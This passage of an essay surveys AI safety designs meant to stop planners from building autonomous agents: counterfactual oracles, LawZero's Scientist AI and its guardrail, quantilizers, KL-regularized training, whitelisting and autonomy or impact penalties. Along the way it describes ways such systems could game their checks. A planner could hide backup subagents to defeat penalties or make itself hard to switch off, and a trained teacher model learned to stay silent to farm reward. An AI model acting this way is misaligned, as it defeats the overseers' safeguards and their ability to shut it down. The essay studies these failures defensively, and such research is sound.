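When the answer is erased, the expected penalty is the variance of F plus the squared distance between *o* and the expected value of F. The oracle cannot change the variance, so its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

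Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, they reacted, and the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the prediction. For a company that earns 6 when the prediction is erased unread, the correct prediction is 6, but if people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero only on the predictions that nobody read.

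Erasures cause a problem when the questions are about plans. The automatic system can score a forecast of Plan A's cost only if people follow Plan A after the erasure, just as scoring an answer about a medical treatment requires somebody to test the treatment. Following plans A, B or C is an ordinary expense, but following Plan D means starting the agent. If one answer in a hundred goes unread, people who ask about several hundred plans like D will have to start several agents just to keep the forecasts accurate, without having seen the forecasts for those plans.

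Asking the oracle for a plan instead of a forecast would be worse, because the automatic system would have to have the plan carried out in order to score it, without anyone having read it.

### A yes or no about a theorem

Arbital, an online encyclopaedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the articles on AI, describes an even narrower oracle. It reports only whether a statement is provable in standard set theory, the axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. This one-bit answer is too short to contain the design of an agent. If the oracle must also give its proof to a simple checker that passes on only the verdict, it can't claim a proof that doesn't exist. Arbital argues that the restrictions that make this oracle safer also make it less useful, because it is hard to see how knowing that a theorem has a proof would help with the problems people want a very capable AI to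 solve.

People would have to formally define sales, deliveries and shelves before they could ask about Plan A, and the answer would hold only for those definitions, as with proofs about programs. They could not state the question for Plan D, because its code does not exist.

Still, proofs have become much easier to get since Arbital made this argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly all the results came from one agent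 answering one prompt.

Only part of this work has been verified. About 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals less than 24 hours after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and OpenAI revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct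 or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A computer can check a Lean proof, but someone still has to confirm that the formal version expresses what people wanted to know. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, but a different one from the one in the paper.

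OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of physics, is closer to a trial of Arbital's oracle than the 722 manuscripts, which are free text. The company announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, but it has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Everyone else has received roughly one bit of information, and Hindustan Times reports that the claim remains in question until people outside the committee are satisfied. A trusted checker could remove that doubt, but it would not help mathematicians who want to understand a result and build on it. Mint reports that some doubt whether even the full AI-written solutions are clear enough for that.

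According to the reporting, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model poses its own. A one-bit oracle that also chooses the question sends far more than one bit, because its choice of question can carry a message.

Arbital's argument has probably lost some force for mathematics and the fields that use it. In October OpenAI also released a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. The hypothesis matters in fields from computational biology to database management. These results don't help with physical tasks such as stocking shelves.

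### A probability for any statement

Scientist AI gives up less usefulness, because people can ask it for the probability of anything that they can express as a true-or-false statement. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to AI agents. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The researchers foresaw three uses: speeding up scientific research, checking the proposed actions of AI agents, and helping to build smarter AI more safely. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is now developing the design.

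Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They want to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. Restricting answers to probabilities limits the affordances, and the training is meant to prevent goals.

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Ideally Q equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability found by starting with a broad range of possible explanations of the world and weighting them by how well they account for the data.

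Ordinary language models learn to continue text, much of which people wrote to persuade, sell or deceive. LawZero therefore wants to sort the training data first, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said at a certain time and place. For example, Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would be recorded as the fact that he wrote it. If the internet filled with pages calling the Earth flat, the Predictor would learn about the people who write such pages, but would have no particular reason to treat their claim as true.

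This leaves few plain facts outside science, so the Predictor might get too little practice at judging what is true in, say, retail. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, reply that whenever a record has the form "A wrote X", training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, so the Predictor has to estimate its probability. They assume that facts will usually be the best explanation of what people say, and that the Predictor will carry the habit of separating facts from what people say over to new subjects. Both assumptions still need experimental confirmation. The paper also sets requirements for the sorting step but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

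The other safeguard is meant to avoid rewarding the Predictor for influencing the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on the Brazilian team who has to predict Brazil's results. He can make his prediction correct by predicting a loss and then playing badly. Developers therefore train the Predictor on a fixed data set and score it only on how well it accounts for those data. They may not use what happened after an answer went out, even to choose between saved versions of the model, but later observations can enter a new data set for a later training run.

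LawZero calls this consequence invariance. In the formal version, one swaps possible futures that were equally likely beforehand, and training must treat the Predictor the same way after the swap. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number *z* that goes up or down by one at each step, with the published prediction influencing which way it goes. The swap exchanges up and down. Let *b*(*z*) be the Predictor's bias towards "up" at *z*. A Predictor that is unaffected by the swap must satisfy

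*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*).

The rule does not allow a Predictor to steer the number towards 5, because that would mean pushing up at both 3 and −3. It does allow steering towards 0, which would mean pushing down at 3 and up at −3. The rule therefore protects only against goals that the swap changes, and the paper leaves open how many real goals are like that.

The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked. For a published forecast, the code around the Predictor looks for an answer that will be right once people have read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, that means solving *q* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*q*, which gives *q* = 10.5, whereas the counterfactual oracle would answer 6. Sometimes several answers would each come true if published, and the code must then choose among them by explicit criteria that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that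 ensuring that the Predictor evaluates such "what if you answered *q*" questions accurately is still an open problem.

### Withholding the answer

A harmless-looking number can still help someone do harm, so LawZero adds a guardrail. The designers describe a harmful event H in words. Before the surrounding code, called the Scaffold, releases an answer *q*, it asks the Predictor how likely H is if *q* goes out and how likely it is if the user gets nothing. It then calculates

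rise in risk = logit P(H | *q* released) − logit P(H | *q* withheld),

where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and counts a negative result as zero. If the rise reaches a chosen threshold, the user receives the word "noprediction" instead of a number.

In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent probability that the statement is true. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause an event the designers count as harmful. That is far too high, so the Scaffold withholds the answer. The rule also depends on the chance of harm without the release, which LawZero does not give. The rise in log-odds would be about 3.75 if that chance were 1 percent, but only about 0.05 if it were 29 percent, and a guardrail with any ordinary threshold would then release the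 figure.

Designers worried about agent construction could define H as somebody starting a program that pursues the goal by itself. Suppose a user then asks whether Plan D would keep the shelves full for a year, and the Predictor's answer is 95 percent. Publishing that figure would make it more likely that someone carries out Plan D, so the Scaffold should withhold it. The Scaffold could release the figure for Plan C, because Plan C's program is not an agent. In theory, this is much more selective than a ban on programs.

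Users can also learn something from a refusal. If the Predictor had given Plan D a low probability of success, the guardrail would have released the figure, because it would have put people off the plan. A user who gets numbers for A, B and C but not for D can therefore guess that D is likely to work. Users can likewise infer from a refusal about the toxin that the recipe may be worth trying. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option. For that to be true here, the Scaffold would have to refuse whole classes of questions, whatever the answers were.

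Fornasiere and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for public access. Users could ask only factual questions, and none about the behaviour of agents. For example, they could not ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to synthesize LSD. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that these two constraints may be enough, with another copy of Scientist AI filtering out forbidden questions and others likely to cause serious harm.

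The rule closes an obvious gap, since a good forecast of what an expert would do is itself a plan. But it is hard to decide which questions the rule should forbid. A question about Plan D is a question about what an agent will do, and so is a question about whether Plan A will work, because that depends on suppliers, clerks and customers, who are agents too. A strict reading would therefore block questions about nearly every plan that involves people. A looser reading would forbid only asking what somebody would do, and users could then propose the steps themselves and ask whether they would work, as in the toxin example.

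### What the safety bound assumes

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. "Dangerous" means that, even behind the guardrail, its answers over the whole deployment would raise the log-odds of H by more than an agreed amount. The bound is

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

The definitions of R and C group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor is from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The proof assumes that such a C exists. The dangerous share within each band is then at most C × R after training, so the same is true overall. If R is one in a billion, the chance is at most one in a million when C is 1,000, but the bound rules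 nothing out when C is a billion.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. The harm occurs only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

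Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, because a Predictor with one wrong idea about what makes people vulnerable could make all 10,000 for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but reply that it should be rare, because it would tend to conflict with the Predictor's other answers and so raise its training loss. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, though training could still favour them by accident.

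The wider safety argument needs several further assumptions:

- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions in order to steer the Predictor's answers towards harm.
- The data contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. The bound measures risk by the ideal Predictor's beliefs, which may be wrong about the world.
- The ideal Predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Many answers can each stay below the threshold and still add up to a large risk.

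Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

For plans that build agents, the argument's most important limit is that it sets aside harms that a single mistaken answer is likely to cause. One answer may be enough to get Plan D's agent started, if the guardrail underestimates the risk of releasing it. The Predictor may not even have to make a mistake, because if Plan D really has a 95 percent chance of keeping the shelves full, an accurate answer persuades the user to build the agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor.

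### Asking for the odds of many plans

Suppose a user asks how likely each of the four plans is to succeed, and the Predictor answers 60, 70, 80 and 95 percent for A to D. The user picks D. The Predictor answered honestly and has no preference for D, but together the user and the Predictor have compared the plans and chosen the one most likely to succeed, as a planner would.

With four plans this hardly matters, since the user already knew about Plan D. But a language model can write a million candidates, and a short script can submit them all and keep the one with the best odds. Choosing one plan from a million takes about 20 bits, far more than the two bits in the example with the list. The script is also the loop that Karnofsky sketched for his tool, so Armstrong's objection that plans that create an AI will rank near the top applies here too.

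In principle, the user could find a plan without supplying any candidates, by asking the Predictor about statements that are either true or false, such as "The shortest plan with a 90 percent chance of keeping the shelves full begins with a letter from A to M." Each confident answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, and about 67 such answers would spell out "build an agent". A real Predictor might have to search so many plans to answer that it would return a probability near 50 percent. Still, limiting each answer does not limit what a user can learn from a long series of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke's precaution of checking each answer before asking the next question would not help, because every answer here is correct.

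Bengio and colleagues allow for a guardrail that takes account of the user's earlier questions. They also mention giving a deployment a total risk budget that each release uses up part of, but leave the details to future work. A user could still spread the questions over many accounts, or run a private copy of the Predictor without the guardrail.

LawZero's design already includes a generator that could write the candidates. It proposes hypotheses and explanations, which the Predictor then evaluates. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator need not meet the same safety standard as the Predictor, because a neutral judge can reject its misleading arguments. This seems reasonable for hypotheses, where the question is whether they are true. But if the generator proposed plans and the Predictor estimated whether they would work, Plan D would pass because it would work, leaving only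 the guardrail to block it.

Bengio and colleagues concede that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. They expect some such use, because many tasks involve searching, running experiments and using tools. They propose putting the agency in the Scaffold, where people can read the goals and the rules for choosing actions, and keeping it out of the Predictor's training. This would improve on an agent whose goals nobody can inspect, but it does less to prevent agent construction, because a Scaffold with the readable goal of keeping the shelves full could still select Plan D. The paper leaves the safety of such Scaffolds to later work, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as part of its current research.

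The Predictor might be more useful for checking plans from another planner. Iulian Serban, LawZero's director of research and development, expects it to examine the actions of other AI systems and block harmful ones. It could also estimate the probability that carrying out a plan would start an agent, or that the agent would then cause some specified harm. A person reviewing Plan D cannot tell what its last step will lead to, so even a rough probability would help if well calibrated.

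So far LawZero has offered arguments and proofs that this is possible, but few experimental results. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The paper with the safety bound, which followed that summer, still lists tests of contextualization and of the Predictor's caution about uncertain answers as future work.

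## Staying close to what people would propose

A planner that searches for the best possible plan will find Plan D even if almost nobody would have suggested it. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) instead proposes a planner that picks at random from the better plans that people might plausibly propose. Taylor was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

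### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers first need a trusted distribution γ, which assigns a probability γ(*a*) to each plan *a*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to perform it. The quantilizer sorts the plans from best to worst expected result and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*. It then picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to their probabilities. At *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks the best plan anyone would ever propose.

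The plans it keeps have a total probability of *q*, so choosing among them divides each one's probability by *q*. A plan at the cut-off may get less than that, and plans below it get nothing. If Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan *a*, then for every plan

Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*.

Adding this up over all plans of some kind gives Taylor's guarantee that if those plans have total probability *p* in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most *p*/*q*. The guarantee holds even if nobody can recognize the dangerous plans or has thought of them.

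The same reasoning limits harm that the planner's estimate leaves out. If that harm is never negative, its expected value is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the planner picked at random from people's proposals. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm has a better expected result.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the planner's estimate can leave out benefits as well as harms. The guarantee on results still holds if those benefits have an upper limit. Without one, people's proposals may do well on average only because a few have huge hidden benefits that make up for hidden disasters, and the quantilizer may keep the disasters and discard the benefits. The limit *p*/*q* on how often it picks a given kind of plan holds either way.

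Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score the system received differed from what the designer wanted. They did better than systems trained to maximize the score. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better in a game about a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including video pinball, the only one of the three where the theory guaranteed anything.

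### The four plans

In the four-plan example, Plan C yields 20,000 and Plan D 60,000. Suppose people propose A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.6999, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.0001, and *q* is 0.05. The quantilizer keeps all of D's probability and fills the remaining 0.0499 with C. It therefore picks D with probability 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002 and C with probability 0.998, for an expected yield of

0.998 × 20,000 + 0.002 × 60,000 = 20,080.

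Now suppose that 3 percent of proposals are for D, at A's expense. The quantilizer picks D with probability 0.03/0.05 = 0.6.

| Probability that people propose D | *q* | Probability that the quantilizer picks D | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 20,080 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 24,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 60,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 44,000 |

The expected yield rises with the chance of picking D, so an operator who looks only at results will be pleased as the protection disappears. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, raises this worry about *q*, describing it as a knob that seems to improve performance as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

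The guarantee weakens as agent-building becomes more common in the trusted distribution. In 2015 it was easy to assume that agent-building was rare. MIRI compared the quantilizer with a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough and may therefore build a maximizer, since a maximizer's results are usually good enough. A quantilizer avoids handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unusual under the distribution. But people now routinely write programs that pursue goals by themselves, and a shop manager who asks around for ways to keep the shelves full may well hear Plan D several times in a week.

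There is also no reason for the agent in Plan D to be a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in the agents it builds. The bound limits how often Plan D starts, but not how hard the program searches afterwards.

Even when D is rare, the risk adds up. A shop that asks for a new plan every day, with D at 0.002 each time, has about a 52 percent chance of getting it within a year. If the shop drew a person's proposal at random each day instead, the chance would be about 4 percent. Choosing a plan one step at a time is worse, because each choice can multiply the probability of a bad sequence by 1/*q*. Over ten steps with *q* = 0.05, the limit on that probability rises by a factor of 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. That makes the limit useless, so the quantilizer has to choose among whole plans.

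It is also hard to confirm that D is rare. If reviewers read *n* random proposals and find no agent, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 0.0001, they would have to read about 30,000 proposals and be able to recognize an agent if any of them contained one.

### Taking the agents out of the distribution

The obvious repair is to remove agent-constructing plans and rescale the remaining probabilities. In both versions of the example, C's share is then at least 0.05, so the quantilizer always picks C, which yields 20,000. The repair lowers expected yield by only 80 where D was rare, but by 24,000 where D was common.

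Designers then need a test that recognizes the plans they want to remove, which the original guarantee did not require. The test does not have to be perfect. Suppose it misses one in ten of the proposals for D when D makes up 3 percent of the total. About 0.3 percent of the remaining proposals are for D, and the quantilizer picks it with a probability of about 6 percent. A maximizer used with the same test would pick D if even one version of it got through, so the test is more useful with a quantilizer.

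One could instead collect proposals from before such programs were common. That would make D rare again, but it would also lose everything useful people have learned to propose since then.

### An imitation of people

A real planner would have to use a model trained to imitate people, because it has no access to the true distribution of human proposals. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model can fail even where staying close to what people would actually propose would be safe.

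They study a relative of the quantilizer that developers use on language models. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, they penalize it for moving away from a base model that only predicts text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)),

where π is the trained system and β is the base model. Natural logarithms give the distance in units called nats. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its trusted distribution is at most ln(1/*q*), or about 3 nats for *q* = 0.05.

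The problem arises because KL divergence depends on the order of its two terms. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(planner‖imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(planner‖people), which can still be infinite. For example, if people never propose Plan D, the imitator might still give it a probability of 0.001 because it has seen too little data to rule D out. A planner that copies the imitator exactly then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 could pick D with probability 0.02 when using the imitator, but would never pick it when using people's true distribution.

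Cohen and colleagues prove a more troubling result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any explanation that fits the data so far, a slightly longer program produces the same behaviour until some event that has never happened before, then maximizes the planner's goal. Both fit the data equally well, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the second program at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Once the event occurs, the planner can follow the second program with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, however long it continues and however careful the people were.

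More training data barely helps. It rules out the simplest triggering events because they have already happened, but others almost as simple remain. The complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

### The silent teacher

In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from 2023, as both the base model and the environment. The trained system played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers built the teacher so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

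With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used most of its budget near the start, because Mixtral predicts more silence once a conversation is silent. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's about 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher's about 89 percent.

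A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly meet a student's remarks with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from people than from the base model that imitates them. Making the conversations longer under the same total budget left the share of silent turns about the same with 10 nats and raised it with 20.

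This supports only part of the theory. The proof depends on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple, but silence is simple for reasons other than maximizing reward. The experiment also involved no planning or building of agents. Still, Plan D is a worrying candidate for the same failure because it too is simple to describe.

### A more cautious imitator

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose regularizing to a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda defined in earlier work. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. Suppose one model gives the four plans probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 and 0, and another gives 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.10. The pessimistic imitator uses 0.60, 0.25, 0.05 and 0. These add up to 0.90, and the imitator asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the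 time.

If the set includes the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. A planner that is close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to the people, and it is forbidden from doing anything they would never do. Requests for help become rarer over time.

Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect any such limit to hold back superhuman performance. Agent construction poses a further problem because the remedy closes the gap between the imitator and the people it imitates, and those people do propose Plan D. If every plausible model gives Plan D a probability of 0.03, the pessimistic imitator does too.

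Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that can run on existing models. It takes *k* models, of which at least *s* should be safe, without knowing which ones. In each round it draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with probability

(average of the *s* lowest probabilities for that answer) / (average of all *k*).

The method gives no answer after *R* failed rounds. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models, much like the quantilizer's bound with *R* in place of 1/*q*. Suppose there are three models and *s* = 2. If one model always proposes Plan D and the other two never would, the method never accepts it. If all three propose it 3 percent of the time, the method accepts it whenever one of them proposes it.

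The method doesn't select for good plans, and taking the best of 20 accepted answers would raise the limit on risk by another factor of 20. Kalai and colleagues also warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and then the method often gives no answer. Asking the models to choose from a short list of plans would probably help, because they could then give the same answer even if they would have worded the plan differently.

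Other researchers apply pessimism to the score instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with a reward model trained to score cautiously, a system trained without a KL penalty did better than one trained with it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. It proves that this outperforms ordinary best-of-N sampling, but only in a simplified setting.

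Best-of-N is also an easy substitute for a quantilizer. With 20 proposals from the four-plan distribution, it returns D with probability 0.002 when D is rare and about 0.46 when D makes up 3 percent of the distribution. Scoring unfamiliar answers cautiously might reduce the first figure, but would do little to reduce the second, because people propose D often enough in that case for it to be familiar.

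### Allowing only approved steps

Whitelisting is a strict way of staying close to what people would propose. A plan may use only kinds of steps that people have already approved. Any plan with another kind of step has a probability of zero, which stays zero when divided by *q*. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout proposed whitelisting for a different problem, in which a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way. Designers would list a few acceptable effects and penalize all others, so they wouldn't have to foresee that the robot might knock over a vase.

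Whether a plan passes depends on how specifically the list describes each step. If the list includes "hire a programmer" and "start the finished program", Plan D passes. If it names particular programs that someone has inspected, Plan C can pass with its ordering program, but Plan D cannot because its program does not exist yet. "Send an email" is also too broad, since the email may contain a request to build an agent.

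A fine-grained list also blocks harmless plans because they are new. Suppose the planner finds that the shop could share a delivery van with the bakery next door. If nobody has approved sharing a van, the planner cannot propose it, even if the manager could easily have judged the plan. A quantilizer could still pick that plan if people sometimes suggest it.

The planner can still combine approved steps in new ways. Twenty kinds of step allow about ten trillion different ten-step sequences, and many useful plans are new only in the order of their steps. But hiring a contractor, paying for computer time and sharing the password to the ordering account may each be routine and may together provide everything an agent needs.

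Designers could let the planner submit an unlisted step for approval, which would allow the shared van after a short review. But a shop that keeps asking to run slightly different ordering programs will eventually want one list entry that covers them all, and an entry that broad may also cover Plan D's program.

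## Penalizing plans that rely on autonomous components

A ban or a whitelist requires someone to decide yes or no on each program. A penalty leaves Plan D available but lowers its score according to how much it relies on autonomous components, which are parts that make their own choices after the plan starts.

### Calculating the penalty

Let V be the value the planner expects from a plan, and V₀ the value it would expect if fixed behaviour replaced every autonomous component. The difference V − V₀ is the plan's dependence, and

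score = V − λ(V − V₀),

where λ is a weight that the designers choose.

In the four-plan example, Plan D yields 60,000. Suppose it would yield only 12,000 if its program placed the same order every week instead of choosing what to buy. Its dependence is then 48,000. Plan C's program already follows a fixed rule, so its dependence is zero and it keeps its full 20,000. C outranks D when

60,000 − 48,000λ < 20,000, or λ > 40,000/48,000 ≈ 0.83.

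Choosing C instead of D costs the shop 40,000, compared with 46,000 under the plain ban.

The formula is equivalent to (1 − λ)V + λV₀. At λ = 1, V drops out and D's score is 12,000. This score is much easier to check, because a reviewer only has to estimate what a fixed weekly order would bring in, not what an unwritten program will do. If λ is below 1, the planner gets some credit for the agent's work, and if λ is above 1, that work counts against the plan.

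A λ just above 0.83 is therefore risky. The planner could add Plan C's program to Plan D as a backup, to take over if the agent stops choosing. The combined plan still yields 60,000, but with the agent's choices frozen it yields 20,000, so its dependence falls to 40,000. At λ = 0.9 it scores 24,000, which is higher than C's score, and it scores lower than C only if λ is above 1.

Setting λ above 1 can have the side effect of rewarding the planner for including a bad agent. Suppose a plan would yield 12,000 with its agent frozen but only 5,000 with the agent running, because the agent makes bad purchases. The dependence is then −7,000, and at λ = 1.5 the plan scores 15,500. Designers can prevent this by counting negative dependence as zero.

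### What someone has to decide first

The calculation's main assumption is that someone has marked which parts are autonomous. If nobody marks Plan D's program as autonomous, the penalty doesn't reduce D's 60,000, whatever λ is.

People also make choices after a plan starts. If the designers mark the clerk in Plan A as autonomous, the calculation replaces her with someone who places every order on the list even when the price has doubled. Plan A then loses points for relying on the judgment that makes it safe. The designers can avoid this penalty by leaving people unmarked, but then a plan gets full credit for any agent that a contractor sets up.

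Someone also has to choose the replacement. The 12,000 came from one fairly arbitrary choice, and others change the result considerably:

| What replaces the program's choices | Value of D that remains | Dependence | C outranks D when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | 0 | 60,000 | 0.67 |
| The same order every week | 12,000 | 48,000 | 0.83 |
| The best fixed schedule, chosen with hindsight | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1.33 |

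The first and last values here are only illustrations. The choice of replacement can affect Plan C too. If the replacement has to be a fixed list of orders, C's program can no longer respond to stock levels. If this lowered C's value by 5,000 and the weekly order were D's replacement, λ would have to exceed about 0.93.

The calculation must also freeze all the autonomous components at once. If a plan builds two agents that can each do the whole job, it still works when only one is frozen, so it would appear not to depend on agents.

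Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) makes a similar comparison. An AI has the goal of getting a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others. Someone will announce the right door while the AI is asleep, but the AI can program a robot to go in its place. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1 percent of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. Armstrong uses the word "subagent" for an agent that another AI system creates. He hoped to use such differences to measure how much information a subagent processes, though he thought the idea would probably fail on its own.

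He then adds a guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, whereas a robot that has to talk its way past him must make many choices. The dependence penalty measures how much a plan relies on later choices, so the planner would prefer the bomb, which involves almost no autonomy, to the conversation. This is a basic weakness of the penalty, because a plan can do terrible harm without relying on any later choices.

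### Making the plan fail without the AI

A related rule requires the plan to fail if the AI that made it is removed. Armstrong summarizes it as "If you die, you fail". Under this rule, the AI must not have much influence after it stops, which seems to exclude building an agent that carries on by itself.

He objects that the rule rewards building powerful subagents that carefully undo their own work if the AI is destroyed. In the shop, the planner could propose a program that keeps the shelves full while the planner is running and sends the stock back as soon as the planner stops. The plan would fail without the planner, as the rule requires. But the shop would still have an agent, and the manager would have a new reason not to switch the planner off.

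The dependence penalty has a similar problem. An unmarked second program could watch the first and take over if the first program's choices became fixed. Designers calculating the penalty would freeze only the first program, so the plan would still yield 60,000 and its dependence would be zero. Under both rules, designers compare the real plan with an imagined case in which something is missing, and a capable planner can prepare for that case.

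### Attainable utility preservation

Impact penalties measure how much a system changes the world, so they don't require marking agents. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes the best-developed of these penalties, attainable utility preservation (AUP). Alexander Turner also proposed whitelisting, under the name TurnTrout.

AUP is meant for systems whose designers may have given them the wrong goal. A factory robot with a badly written goal might break expensive equipment before anyone can correct it. The designers can't list everything the robot should leave alone, but breaking equipment makes many other goals harder to achieve. AUP therefore penalizes actions that change the system's ability to achieve a range of other goals.

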